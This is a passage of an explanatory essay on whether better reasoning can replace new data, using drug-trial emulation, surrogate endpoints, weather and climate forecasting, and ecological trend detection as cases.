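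The best-known test of the method is RCT-DUPLICATE, in which a consortium emulated 32 randomised trials and compared its results with theirs. According to *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results*, the consortium picked trials that mattered to regulators and whose patients, treatments and outcomes it could identify in insurance claims. The claims came from two American commercial databases, which begin in 2003 and 2004, and from Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people. For each trial, the researchers compared patients who started the drug with patients who started an alternative, matching them on what the claims showed about their health.

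The consortium reported in 2023 a correlation of 0.82 between the two sets of results, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly. The correlation was 0.93 for the 16 trials that the records could imitate closely and 0.53 for the other 16. The researchers made this split after seeing the results, so the 0.93 may be too high. Rachel Heyard and colleagues later traced much of the disagreement to three features of the trials. Some trials began treatment in hospital, where insurance claims do not list individual drugs. Some made patients stop an existing medicine when they joined, which doctors seldom do in ordinary care. In others, the drug took a long time to work, and routine records tend to miss delayed effects.

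A larger review found less favourable results. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared 106 pairs of emulations and trials and found a correlation of 0.58, which rose to 0.83 among the 62 pairs with the closest imitation. In 84 of the 106 pairs, the results differed by no more than chance would explain, though that test is easy to pass when both estimates are imprecise. The emulations were almost unbiased on average, but the direction of their errors varied by disease. Their risk ratios averaged 24% below the trials' ratios for blood clots in the veins and 20% above them for respiratory outcomes.

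*Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies*, an earlier comparison of drug studies drawn from 29 reviews, reached a similar result with a wider range of methods. Observational studies and trials agreed well on average, but 43% of the individual comparisons differed by an "extreme" amount. Agreement on average is of limited help to a doctor choosing a treatment, who needs the answer for one drug.

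Good emulations also need a drug that many people already take. They work best on new uses for old drugs, or on patients whom trials leave out, such as pregnant women and the very old.

Hormone therapy after menopause is the most famous case in which a trial contradicted records. In the Nurses' Health Study, which sent questionnaires to tens of thousands of American nurses every two years, women taking hormones had about 40% less heart disease than women who had never taken them. Millions of women took hormones, partly for this reason. The Women's Health Initiative then randomly assigned 16,608 women to combined hormones or a placebo. The investigators stopped the trial in 2002, after about five years, when the women on hormones had more breast cancer and 29% more heart disease than those on the placebo.

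Many people blamed confounding, since women who took hormones tended to be richer and healthier. But in 2008 Miguel Hernán and colleagues reanalysed the nurses' records as if they came from a trial and found that much of the error came from comparing current users with women who had never used hormones. If hormones cause heart attacks soon after a woman starts them, some of the women harmed will have died or stopped taking them before the next questionnaire, so they won't be counted among the current users.

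Hernán's group instead counted every woman from the time she started. In the first two years, starters had a 42% higher rate of heart disease than other women, though with wide uncertainty, and over the whole period there was almost no difference. The nurses had also been closer to menopause than the trial's participants and had been followed for longer. Once the group allowed for both, little of the gap between the nurses' results and the trial's remained.

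So the nurses' records did contain a warning, and a better analyst might have found it before 2002, which is a point in favour of intelligence. But Hernán and colleagues already knew the trial's result when they did their analysis. In 2001 a reader would have seen one skilled analysis showing a large benefit and perhaps another showing early harm, with no trial result to show which was right.

### Early markers

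Researchers can shorten a trial by measuring a surrogate endpoint, a marker such as blood pressure or tumour size that stands in for how patients feel, function or survive. The marker changes sooner than the outcome it stands in for, and a drug often affects it more strongly. If a cancer drug has a hazard ratio of 0.6 for tumour growth and 0.8 for death, the trial needs about 161 cases of growth to detect the first effect but 845 deaths to detect the second.

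Accepting surrogate endpoints also has a large economic effect. The FDA accepts them in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers and about half of those for solid tumours. Teslo cites a 2015 study which found that blood cancers attracted 112% more private research investment than solid tumours.

A marker can safely replace an outcome in a trial only if it captures the drug's whole effect on that outcome. Even a marker that predicts who will die may fail this test, because a drug can change the marker without changing the cause of death, or can do harm in another way. Blood pressure has worked well as a marker for strokes, since many kinds of drug that lower it also prevent them. The amount of HIV in the blood has also worked well as a marker.

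Irregular heartbeats proved to be a misleading marker of whether a drug would prevent deaths. People who have extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, and in the 1980s doctors widely prescribed drugs that suppress the extra beats. An American trial enrolled 1,498 such patients in whom the drugs encainide or flecainide had already suppressed the extra beats. After an average of ten months, the death rate was more than twice as high on the drugs, with 63 deaths compared with 26 on placebo.

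Better biological knowledge has made such mistakes less likely but has not ended them. Studies of inherited differences suggest that lipoprotein(a), a particle that carries cholesterol in the blood, helps cause heart disease. Novartis's drug pelacarsen lowers it. In September 2026 Novartis said the drug had not reduced heart attacks or strokes in a late-stage trial, KSL reports. BioinvestGPT had predicted success, its only wrong prediction among the six.

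Doctors often learn that a drug slows a cancer before they learn whether it helps patients live longer. In November 2026, Gardner reported in *Summit shares rebound with frontline lung cancer data* that adding the drug ivonescimab to chemotherapy delayed the growth of lung cancer longer than the standard drug Keytruda did. Whether patients also live longer is still uncertain.

Machines may well find better markers by combining data from many old trials. But researchers can only confirm a marker by comparing it with the outcome in trials that ran to the end, and the marker can stop predicting that outcome when a drug works in a new way. Teslo describes a 12-year effort to have regulators accept bone density in place of fractures in osteoporosis trials. She blames scattered data, weak funding and slow rules more than any scientific difficulty. But regulators have a reason to be careful. In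 a trial of 202 women published in 1990, fluoride raised bone density in the spine by 35%, but the new bone was weak, and the women taking fluoride had 72 fractures outside the spine, compared with 24 on placebo.

### Effects that take years

Studying 10,000 people on a drug for one year and studying 1,000 people for ten years both provide 10,000 patient-years of data, but only the longer study can show what happens in the tenth year. Adding patients to the one-year study cannot replace data from later years unless researchers assume those years will resemble the first.

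From the 1940s, doctors gave pregnant women diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic hormone, to prevent miscarriage. In 1971 doctors in Boston described eight young women with a rare vaginal cancer, seven of whose mothers had taken the hormone. The daughters were between 15 and 22 when the cancer appeared, so a trial of a million mothers in 1950 would not have revealed the risk by 1955. A reasoner with all the data then available would have had little reason to single out this harm from thousands that seemed equally possible.

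Benefits can be just as slow to appear. The vaccine against human papillomavirus reached patients in 2006 because it prevented the abnormal cells that can turn into cervical cancer. Those cells were a good marker, but direct evidence that the vaccine prevents cancer came in 2020, when a study of 1.7 million Swedish girls and women found 88% less cervical cancer among those vaccinated before they were 17. By relying on the marker, countries that began vaccinating in 2006 started 14 years earlier than if they had waited for that evidence.

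Ageing is the extreme case. Amodei thinks the most important need there may be a reliable marker of ageing that a drug cannot improve without slowing ageing itself. Scientists already have frozen blood samples taken decades ago from people whose dates of death are now on record. An AI system could search those samples for markers that predicted how long each person lived. But researchers would still have to give people a drug that improves such a marker and wait to see whether it lengthens their lives.

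## Do better models or better observations improve weather and climate forecasts?

Meteorologists can take the observations from any week of the past few decades, forecast the following days with a newer model, and compare the result with the weather that occurred. They can also leave out the satellite or balloon data and see how much worse the forecast becomes, whereas doctors cannot rerun an old trial with half the patients. Weather is therefore probably the best field for measuring how much progress came from new data and how much from better use of data.

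### How a forecast is made

Forecasters work in three stages:

1. Observation. Satellites, aircraft, ships, buoys and ground stations measure the air and the sea. Balloons carry radiosondes, small packages of instruments that radio back temperature, humidity, pressure and wind, usually twice a day.
2. Data assimilation. A program merges the new observations with the model's own forecast from a few hours earlier. The result, called the analysis, is an estimate of the whole atmosphere, including the large parts that nobody measured.
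3. The model run. The model divides the atmosphere into a grid of boxes, calculates from the laws of physics how conditions in each box change over the next few minutes, and repeats this until it reaches the day in question.

Data assimilation works like combining a prior with the results of a trial. Suppose an earlier forecast puts the air above a patch of ocean at 10 °C, with a typical error of 1 degree, and a satellite reads 13 °C, with a typical error of 2. The forecast gets four times the weight of the satellite reading, so the merged estimate is 10.6 °C, with a typical error of about 0.9.

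The forecast deserves that weight because it contains earlier observations. Air that a balloon measured over Chicago on Monday may be over the Atlantic on Wednesday, and the model carries the information along with it. A better model loses less of this information, so it makes every past observation more useful. For the same reason, nobody can divide the credit exactly between models and observations.

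### Who deserves the credit for better forecasts

Peter Bauer, Alan Thorpe and Gilbert Brunet estimated in 2015 that forecasts three to ten days ahead had been gaining about a day of skill per decade, so a six-day forecast was as good as a five-day forecast ten years earlier. Källén and Magnusson (2013), in *Factors influencing skill improvements in the ECMWF forecasting system*, tried to explain 30 years of such gains at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), whose global forecasts are among the best.

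Comparing ECMWF's real forecasts with forecasts from ERA-Interim separates the effect of more observations from the effect of better models and assimilation methods. ERA-Interim is a weather reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that fits a physical model to old observations. It used the same model and assimilation method for every year, so any improvement in its forecasts over the decades must have come from more observations. ECMWF's real forecasts also benefited from changes to the model and assimilation method, so any improvement beyond ERA-Interim's came from those changes.

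To separate these two, Källén and Magnusson used a simple equation for how a forecast's error E grows:

dE/dt = (αE + s)(1 − E/E_max)

Here α is the rate at which existing errors grow, s is the new error a faulty model adds as it runs, and E_max is the error of a forecast that has become useless. A better analysis lowers E at the start and a better model lowers s, which affect the curve differently.

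Improvements to the model contributed the most. Better starting conditions also contributed a lot around 2000, and the growing number of observations contributed less. Källén and Magnusson caution that all the ERA-Interim forecasts date from the satellite era, so the comparison does not show how much the introduction of satellites improved forecasts. It also covers only the middle of the lower atmosphere outside the tropics.

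Much of the gain in forecast accuracy around 2000 probably came from learning to use satellites better. Weather satellites had been measuring radiation from the atmosphere since the 1970s, but forecasting centres first converted those readings into rough temperature profiles, which lost information. In the 1990s they began comparing the measured radiation directly with the radiation their models implied, and in 1997 ECMWF adopted an assimilation method that fits observations from several hours together. Forecasts for the southern hemisphere, which is mostly ocean and has few weather balloons, had been much worse than those for the north and then nearly caught up. But a much better satellite instrument also went into orbit in 1998, so part of the gain came from new data.

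Progress is also hard to see from year to year because some years' weather is easier to forecast. *An evaluation of recent performance of ECMWF's forecasts* (Thorpe, Bauer and colleagues, 2013) reports that one standard score for ECMWF's main forecast stayed flat for more than three years after 2009, even though each upgrade in that period had done better in tests than the system it replaced. The score later began rising again. ECMWF's *Forecast performance in 2020* credits that year's gains to updates of its forecasting system.

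Some upgrades use observations that already exist. Weather stations have measured air temperature two metres above the ground for well over a century. AlphaGalileo's *Forecast upgrade improves wind and temperature predictions* reports that in November 2024 ECMWF began using these readings to help set its forecasts' starting conditions. Forecasts of wind and temperature near the ground improved substantially, though the upgrade included other changes.

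### Leaving observations out

Better models do not necessarily let forecasters manage with fewer observations. Hurricane Sandy struck New Jersey in October 2012 after an unusual left turn, which ECMWF had forecast several days ahead. Tony McNally and colleagues at the centre later reran the forecasts without data from some satellites. Without the polar-orbiting satellites, which supplied about 90% of the observations, the model gave no useful warning four to five days ahead that the storm would hit New Jersey. Leaving out the satellites that stay above one point on the equator made little difference.

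Weather balloons supply relatively few readings, but the readings are accurate and cover many heights. According to The Eyewall's *Weather balloon launch cuts*, they had the second-highest impact of any type of observation in a NASA forecasting model. NBC News' *With fewer weather balloons due to government staffing cuts* reports that Russia halved its launches between January and April 2015, and European forecasters saw their forecasts get worse.

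In 2025, the United States unintentionally began a smaller experiment of this kind. In the National Weather Service's *Temporary Reduction of Radiosonde Observations, from Selected Sites, Effective April 17, 2025* (2025), an official wrote that the service might reduce or suspend weather balloon launches at some sites because of staffing limits. Inside Climate News' *NOAA Cuts Weather Balloon Launches Due to Staff Shortages After DOGE Layoffs* reports that launches had stopped altogether at Kotzebue, Alaska; Omaha, Nebraska; and Rapid City, South Dakota.

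Experts disagreed about how much cutting balloon launches would worsen US weather forecasts. In ABC News' *Experts say US weather forecasts will worsen as DOGE cuts balloon launches*, two former heads of the weather service's parent agency called balloons vital for forecasting when and where it will rain. A meteorologist told NBC News, citing NASA data, that forecasts would be about 15% worse without any balloons. But Mass (2025), in *Will Fewer Balloon Weather Observations Mean Reduced Forecast Skill?*, counted about ten affected sites out of 92 and expected very small effects, because balloons are now a much smaller part of the observing network than they once were.

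These views are compatible. Suppose balloons supply 15% of the precision of the analysis over the United States, and the country loses a tenth of them. The precision falls by 1.5%, which raises the typical error of the analysis by less than 1%. That change would be almost impossible to detect amid the normal variation between years, although it could be larger near the missing sites and downwind of them. The Eyewall notes that when airlines grounded their fleets in 2020 and forecasters lost many aircraft readings, some studies found no effect above the usual noise and others found worse forecasts in some regions.

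Forecasters also use measurements from weather balloons to correct satellite data, because satellite instruments can read too high or too low for years at a time. Balloon measurements are therefore more useful than their small share of the data suggests.

### Learning the weather from the archive

Since 2022, researchers have built forecasting models that contain no physics equations. They train a neural network on a weather reanalysis, usually about 40 years of ECMWF's ERA5. The network learns to predict the state of the atmosphere some hours ahead, often six, from its state at one time. To forecast ten days ahead, the program feeds each prediction back in as the next starting point.

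Google DeepMind's GraphCast, published in 2023, beat ECMWF's best single forecast on 90% of about 1,400 measures. GenCast, which estimates uncertainty by producing many possible forecasts, beat ECMWF's equivalent system on 97% of measures in a test published in 2024. In February 2025, ECMWF began running its own machine-learning model, AIFS, every day alongside its physics-based model.

Learned weather models are one of the clearest cases of better learning extracting more from old data. They are trained on ERA5, a public archive built from observations that weather services had been using for decades. The models leave out the physics but still depend on it, because ERA5 was made by fitting a physical model to those observations. They also need an analysis of today's weather to start from, which requires current data from satellites, balloons and stations.

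Earlier scientists doubted that anyone could forecast the weather well from past data alone. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites one estimate that it would take about 10³⁰ years of records. The estimate assumed that a forecaster would look for a past day almost identical to today and expect the weather to develop as it did then. For example, if a good match requires 32 independent features of the atmosphere to agree, each with a one-in-ten chance, a match occurs about once in 10³² days, or nearly 3 × 10²⁹ years.

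Neural networks need far fewer examples because they learn a smooth rule for how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next, rather than looking for a matching day. They can also apply what they learn about storms in one region to similar storms elsewhere. The old estimate applied to one method and did not set a minimum amount of data for all methods.

Tropical cyclones show how much a learned model can now improve forecasts using existing data. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a model trained on decades of ECMWF analyses and an international record of nearly 5,000 past storms. Its five-day forecasts of a storm's position were off by 230 km on average, against 370 km for ECMWF's physical system. ECMWF's error reached 230 km after about 3.75 days, so the learned model gave roughly 30 hours more warning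 at the same accuracy. Alet and colleagues compare the gain to a decade of ordinary progress.

Most of them work at Google, but an outside test supports the same conclusion. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested FGN, a model of the same design, on storms from 2025 in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* FGN predicted the tracks better than ECMWF's physical system for about 90% of the 41 storms they could compare. It also located the strongest winds more accurately but underestimated their speed, as did GenCast.

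A likely reason is that ERA5 also underestimates the winds. Its grid points are about 30 km apart, too far to capture the narrow ring of fastest wind around a storm's eye, so a network trained on ERA5 alone has no examples of the true peak winds. Alet and colleagues trained their model on the record of past storms too, which includes estimates of those winds. The record is only about 10 megabytes, one two-millionth the size of the analyses, but their model predicted storm strength better than a specialised US hurricane model with a much finer grid. Better reasoning made good use of the record, but meteorologists had to measure the storms first.

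### Storms stronger than any in the archive

Forecasts matter most in rare, extreme weather, where a learned model has few examples or none. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, studied this by removing strong storms from the training data. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record. They took a learned model called FourCastNet and trained versions of it on different parts of ERA5:

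- One version had all the data from 1979 to 2015.
- One had no samples with very low air pressure in the tropics, which removed nearly all storms of Categories 3 to 5, the strongest on the five-point hurricane scale. This took out a quarter of the data.
- One lacked a quarter of the data chosen at random, but kept the strong storms.
- Two lacked strong storms in only one ocean region, either the North Atlantic or the Western Pacific.

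They then tested all the versions on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. The version trained without strong storms forecast ordinary weather as well as the others, but it could not forecast the Category 5 storms. Central pressure falls as a storm strengthens, and in ERA5 the pressure in such storms goes below about 970 hectopascals. This version's forecasts seldom went far below 980. When it started from a storm already stronger than any in its training data, it predicted that the storm would weaken. Its output gave no sign of the error, so a forecaster relying on it would have issued a dangerously mild warning.

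The version that had lost a random quarter of the data did about as well as the full version, so what mattered was the strong storms rather than the amount of data. The versions that lacked strong storms in one ocean did fairly well there because they had learned from similar storms in the other. In the Western Pacific, the version trained without that ocean's strong storms matched the full one on 3 of 13 storms. Storms outside the tropics often have equally low pressure, but they did not help because a different process drives them.

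This ability to transfer between regions makes the problem smaller than it first seems, since a record flood in one place may resemble past floods elsewhere. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* applies the idea to the 2024 rain in Dubai, which had no precedent there. But transfer can't help with an event that is unprecedented everywhere. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* reports that physical models still do better on records. The equations of motion apply to a storm of any strength, so a physical model does not need past examples of similar storms. Learned models can also have trouble with rare behaviour. In *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025), the learned model Pangu-Weather beat physical models on storm tracks overall, but not on tracks with a sudden turn.

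### Chaos and the two-week limit

Even a perfect model's forecasts would eventually fail, because the atmosphere is chaotic and small errors in the starting conditions grow. Suppose the error doubles every two days and the forecast becomes useless once the error is 64 times its starting size, which takes six doublings, or twelve days. Halving the starting error would add only two days. Cutting it tenfold would require an enormous improvement in observation or assimilation and would add less than seven days.

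In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that more detailed observations can extend weather forecasts only up to a limit, which is the strict meaning of the "butterfly effect". The limit exists because errors in small features, such as single clouds, grow much faster than errors in large ones and then spread to larger ones. Suppose errors in features a few hundred kilometres across take 7 days to ruin the forecast of the largest weather patterns. Measuring features half that size might add 3.5 days to the forecast, halving the size again might add 1.75 days, and so on. The total, 7 + 3.5 + 1.75 + ..., never exceeds 14 days, however small the features measured.

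*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the usual forecast limit of about two weeks to a 1966 report in which errors in an early computer model doubled every five days. It also cites later estimates, including one that cutting errors in today's starting conditions tenfold would extend useful forecasts to about 15 days outside the tropics.

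Vonich and Hakim then tested whether better starting conditions could extend forecasts past the limit. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they ran a GraphCast forecast from the ERA5 analysis, compared it with later ERA5 data, and worked out which small changes to the starting conditions would have reduced the error. They made those changes and repeated the process many times. At ten days, the changes cut the error by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. In a smaller set of longer runs, forecasts stayed useful by the common standard for about 27 days, and some skill remained at 33 days.

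Nobody could have made these forecasts in 2020, because Vonich and Hakim used the later weather to choose the starting conditions. They present the result as proof that such starting conditions exist, but leave open whether anyone could find them in time to be useful. It is also unclear whether the improved starting conditions were closer to the real state of the atmosphere. The method adjusts more than ten million numbers, and some of the changes may compensate for GraphCast's mistakes. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting conditions to Pangu-Weather, the four-day forecast error fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast.

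Vonich and Hakim (2026) tested this possibility directly in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*. This time they also tried leaving the starting conditions alone and adjusting GraphCast itself until it matched the later weather. The forecasts improved about as much as they had from adjusting the starting conditions, and mixtures of the two changes worked about equally well. We therefore cannot determine from one model's forecasts how much of the error came from the starting conditions and how much from the model, just as the hospital's records could not separate the drug's effect from the severity of the illness.

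The researchers next used Pangu-Weather's forecasts as extra information. They accepted a change to the starting conditions only if it also improved those forecasts, and otherwise changed only GraphCast. The gap between the two models' average gains fell from 64% to 10%. The smaller gap is reasonable evidence that the remaining changes to the starting conditions were real corrections, though both models were trained on ERA5 and may share some of its errors.

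Another reason for caution is Hassanzadeh and colleagues' finding that learned weather models do not show the butterfly effect. They also trained models to run weather backwards, and these predicted the past with useful skill for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for the future. That should be nearly impossible, since friction and mixing destroy information about the past, and a physical model run backwards breaks down almost at once. They attribute this to ERA5 leaving out the small, fast motions through which errors grow. A network trained on it learns only the average effect of those motions, and so describes an atmosphere smoother and more predictable than the real one.

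They supported this with a simplified mathematical system in which they controlled how much detail the training data contained. With complete data, the network behaved more like the true system but forecast the large-scale pattern about seven times worse. In the same way, a version of Pangu-Weather that steps forward 24 hours at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, and one that steps forward an hour at a time managed only 2. (Part of that difference may come from taking 24 times as many steps, each with its own error.)

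GraphCast's long forecasts may show that the large-scale atmosphere is more predictable than people thought, the explanation Vonich and Hakim lean towards, or that a smoothed model can be made to follow almost any recorded sequence of weather for a month. A month-ahead forecast made before the weather occurred would do much to settle which explanation is right.

### How long a climate trend takes to show

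Climate is the average of the weather over decades, so chaos matters less, but the wait for data is much longer. Suppose someone measures temperature every month and wants to know whether it is rising. Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, give a formula for the number of years needed:

n = [3.3 × (s/w) × √((1 + f)/(1 − f))]^(2/3)

Here s is the typical size of the month-to-month noise, w is the trend per year, and f is the correlation between one month's noise and the next month's. When f is high, warm months tend to follow warm months, so each new reading adds less information and a run of warm months can look like a trend.

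The formula comes from the typical error of a trend estimated from n years of monthly readings, which is about s/n^(3/2) multiplied by the square root above. The power is 3/2 because a longer record has more readings and spreads them over more time. Weatherhead and colleagues count a trend as detected when it is at least twice its typical error. For a 90% chance of detection, the true trend must be about 3.3 times that error, and solving for n gives the formula.

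With noise of 0.1 °C and a correlation of 0.5, detecting a trend of 0.02 °C per year, roughly the recent rate of global warming, takes about 9 years of data. The table, from the same paper, gives the number of years for other cases.

| Noise divided by yearly trend (s/w) | f = 0 | f = 0.5 | f = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 4.1 | 5.7 | 7.8 |
| 5 | 6.5 | 9.2 | 12.8 |
| 20 | 16.3 | 23.4 | 33.3 |
| 100 | 47.8 | 68.7 | 98.7 |

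Better analysis can reduce the noise. In 2011 Grant Foster and Stefan Rahmstorf estimated how much El Niño, volcanic eruptions and changes in the Sun had affected global temperatures, and subtracted those effects. If an analyst can remove half the noise in the example, the time needed to detect the trend falls from about 9 years to about 6. Halving the noise in a clinical trial would cut the number of patients needed by three-quarters, but here it saves only about a third of the time. To detect the trend in a single year, the analyst would have to reduce the noise nearly thirtyfold.

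Many trends are harder to detect than the one in global temperature. If rainfall at one place varies by 10% from month to month and changes by 1% per decade, the last row of the table applies, and detecting the trend takes almost 70 years at a correlation of 0.5. Moving or replacing an instrument partway through can lengthen the wait by half or more, because the analyst must also work out how much of the measured change came from the move or replacement. Ecologists who count animals once a year face a similar problem.

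Choosing where to look can save more time than a cleverer analysis. Carbon dioxide warms the lower atmosphere but cools the stratosphere, the layer above it, where natural variation is small compared with the trend. Benjamin Santer and colleagues calculated in 2025 that scientists with modern instruments could have detected human influence in the stratosphere by about 1885, though no one could measure it then.

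### The long argument over climate sensitivity

Climate sensitivity is how much the world would eventually warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled. In 1979 a committee led by the meteorologist Jule Charney put it between 1.5 and 4.5 °C. The committee relied mainly on climate models from two groups, which gave about 2 °C and about 4 °C. In 2013, after 34 years of new satellites, longer temperature records and faster computers, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews the research for governments, gave the same range.

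The arithmetic is simple in outline. Doubling carbon dioxide traps about 4 extra watts of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface. As the world warms, it sends more heat back into space, and warming stops when the two balance:

sensitivity = 4 / λ

where λ is the extra heat lost per degree of warming. If λ is 1.3 watts per square metre, the sensitivity is 3.1 °C. If it is 0.9, the sensitivity is 4.4, and if it is 1.7, it is 2.4. Most of the uncertainty in λ comes from clouds, which cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight and warm it by trapping heat, and which may change in either direction as the air warms.

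In 2020 Steven Sherwood and 24 colleagues published a narrower range, 2.6 to 3.9 °C, with a probability of two in three. When they varied their assumptions, the range widened to 2.3 to 4.5. They combined three kinds of evidence:

- Physical processes. Theory, detailed simulations and satellite records show how clouds, water vapour and ice respond to warming.
- Warming since the nineteenth century, compared with the extra heat that people have added.
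- Ancient climates, especially the last ice age, when the air held about a third less carbon dioxide than before industry and the world was roughly 5 °C colder.

Three independent estimates, each with an error of 1 degree, combine into one with an error of about 0.6 degrees. If their errors are half-correlated, the combined error is about 0.8 degrees, so treating the estimates as independent when they share a hidden mistake would make the range too narrow. Sherwood and colleagues therefore spent much of their effort on whether their three kinds of evidence were independent. They concluded that a climate sensitivity below 2 °C was hard to reconcile with any of the three. In 2021 the IPCC narrowed its likely range to 2.5 to 4 °C.

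The final step seems to have come mostly from reasoning about existing evidence. Scientists added only seven years of temperature records between 2013 and 2020, but they worked out that slow warming in parts of the Pacific had temporarily made the planet lose heat more easily. This had made low climate sensitivities look more likely in the historical record than they were. Once scientists allowed for this, the historical evidence no longer conflicted with the other evidence.

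Nobody could have done the same in 1979, because much of the evidence did not exist. Scientists published the long Antarctic record linking carbon dioxide with ancient temperatures in 1987, and the satellites that measure the height and thickness of clouds were launched in 2006. Someone could in principle measure how much of the narrowing came from data by applying the 2020 method to only the evidence available in, say, 1990, much as ECMWF reran its forecasts with a fixed model. Until someone does, the fairest reading is that new observations made the narrower range possible and that analysts took several years to derive it from them.

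Later work has relied on both. In 2024 Vince Cooper and colleagues reused ice-age evidence, accounting for where the ice sheets had cooled the oceans, and estimated a climate sensitivity of 2.4 to 3.5 °C. In 2025 Gunnar Myhre and colleagues compared climate models with two decades of satellite measurements of the Earth's heat balance and found that models with low sensitivity did not match the observed trend. James Hansen and colleagues argued in 2023 for a higher sensitivity of about 4.8 °C, partly because they think the ice age was colder than most estimates suggest.

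Part of that dispute concerns aerosols, the fine particles from burning fuel that reflect sunlight and offset some of the warming. If they offset a lot of it, the warming so far implies a high sensitivity. NASA built a satellite called Glory partly to measure aerosols, but its rocket failed in 2011, and a comparable instrument did not reach orbit until 2024.

A sufficiently capable machine could in principle calculate how clouds will respond to warming, because clouds obey known laws and the exact starting state matters little for a long-term average. But the air currents that form many clouds are tens of metres across, and simulating them over the whole globe for decades is far beyond any present computer. Learned models are much faster, but no modern record contains a year with twice the preindustrial level of carbon dioxide. A model trained only on ERA5 would therefore face the same difficulty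 as FourCastNet did when strong storms were removed from its training data. Researchers can train learned models on physical simulations of a warmer world, but the models would then inherit the simulations' errors about clouds.

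## Can ecology manage without long records?

Ecologists work with far fewer observations than meteorologists. Weather services measure the atmosphere many times a day, while an ecologist who counts the seabirds nesting on an island may get one number a year. An oak often takes decades to produce its first acorns, so a study that follows three generations of oaks would outlast the people who began it. Places differ in soil, predators and history, so what happens in one valley may not happen in the next. People also seldom see rare species, so the species most likely to disappear often have the fewest records.

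Most existing records come from North America and western Europe, often from places near roads and towns, and a large share are of birds. *Rare and common vertebrates span a wide spectrum of population trends* used 9,286 series of counts from the public Living Planet Database, covering 2,084 species, or about 3% of known vertebrates. Generalising from these species to the rest repeats the mistake of the scientists who visited only the forest parcels near roads.

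### How many years of counting

White (2019), in *Minimum Time Required to Detect Population Trends*, measured how many years of data it takes to tell whether an animal population is growing or shrinking. He cut the records of 822 populations, each at least 35 years long, into every possible run of consecutive years. He then fitted a straight line to each run and tested whether its slope was statistically significant. The time a population needed was the shortest run length at which at least 80% of its runs had a significant slope.

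The populations needed an average of 15.9 years of records. About 72% needed at least 10 years and 31% needed at least 20. Fish typically needed more than 20.

Ecologists need longer records when counts vary more from year to year, because a few good or bad years can hide a trend or look like one. Suppose a population shrinks by 3% a year and its yearly counts scatter around that trend by 20%. By the reasoning behind the trend formula for temperature, an ecologist needs about 16 annual counts for an 80% chance of detecting the decline, and by then the population has shrunk by almost 40%. If the counts scatter by 40%, she needs about 26, and by then the population has shrunk by more than half.

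White had expected long-lived species to need longer records, but generation length, body size and lifespan explained very little of the variation in the number of years needed. The strength of the trend, the size of the swings and the similarity of each year's count to the last explained about three-quarters of it. This is a problem for the International Union for Conservation of Nature, which keeps the main list of threatened species. Under one of its rules, a species is vulnerable if it has declined by 30% over ten years or three generations. White found that this period is longer than necessary for some populations and too short for others.

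The 15.9-year figure has two weaknesses. Birds made up 747 of the 822 populations. White also found that populations whose counts resembled the previous year's needed shorter records, whereas the formula for temperature implies longer ones. A likely reason is that an ordinary straight-line fit ignores this resemblance, so those populations may need longer records than White found.

Better analysis can still save time. White cites a study that found 11 years of counts were enough to judge the recovery of gray whales in the eastern North Pacific. Officials had those counts eight years before they took the whales off the endangered list. But a long wait is hard to avoid when the change is small. *Population ecology and the management of whale watching operations*, a study of a little-known dolphin population, estimated a change of 1.8% a year, too small to distinguish from no change. A 95% chance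 of detecting a change of that size would require 15 annual surveys, and if it were a decline, about a fifth of the dolphins would be gone by then. White suggests that managers in such cases may do better to act as a precaution before anyone has proved a trend.

### Comparing places instead of waiting

If a cool forest will be 2 °C warmer in fifty years, an ecologist can look at a forest that is 2 °C warmer today and assume that the cool one will come to resemble it. Ecologists call this space-for-time substitution, and they use it to make most maps of where species will live in a warmer world.

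*Reconsidering space-for-time substitution in climate change ecology* (Evans, Adler and colleagues, 2025) identifies two assumptions behind the method. The first is that climate causes the differences between places, or at least that other causes, such as soil, will keep varying with climate as they do now. The second is that plants and animals keep pace with the climate.

In *A species' response to spatial climatic variation does not predict its response to climate change*, Perret, Evans and Sax (2024) tested the method on ponderosa pine, a common tree in the western United States. Trees add wider rings in years when they grow faster, so old wood contains a yearly growth record that researchers can use without waiting. The rings in this study went back as far as 1900, according to the University of Arizona's *Scientists might be using a flawed strategy*.

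Pines grow faster in warmer places, which suggested that warming would help them. But within any one place, the trees grew more slowly in warmer years. Growth since 1980 matched the prediction from earlier warm and cool years well, while the prediction from comparing places was wrong in both direction and size.

The two comparisons can conflict. Suppose that trees grow 0.2 mm a year more in a place 1 °C warmer, but that each tree grows 0.1 mm less in a year 1 °C warmer than usual. For 2 °C of warming, comparing places gives a gain of 0.4 mm and comparing years gives a loss of 0.2 mm. Both sets of measurements can be correct. Trees in warm places may have genes that heat has selected over many generations, which a tree in a cool place can't acquire. As with the hospital's patients, the groups differ in more than one way.

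Evans and colleagues cite similar reversals in other trees, grasslands, wild herbs and birds, and call the pattern "not uncommon", but these examples don't show how often the method fails. Blois and colleagues (2013), in *Space can substitute for time in predicting climate-change effects on biodiversity*, got a more favourable result from fossil pollen in eastern North America. Predictions from differences between places were about 72% as accurate as predictions from changes over time. Those changes took thousands of years, long enough for forests to migrate, so the two results are compatible. Comparing places may eventually give the right prediction for the pines too, if better-adapted trees replace today's.

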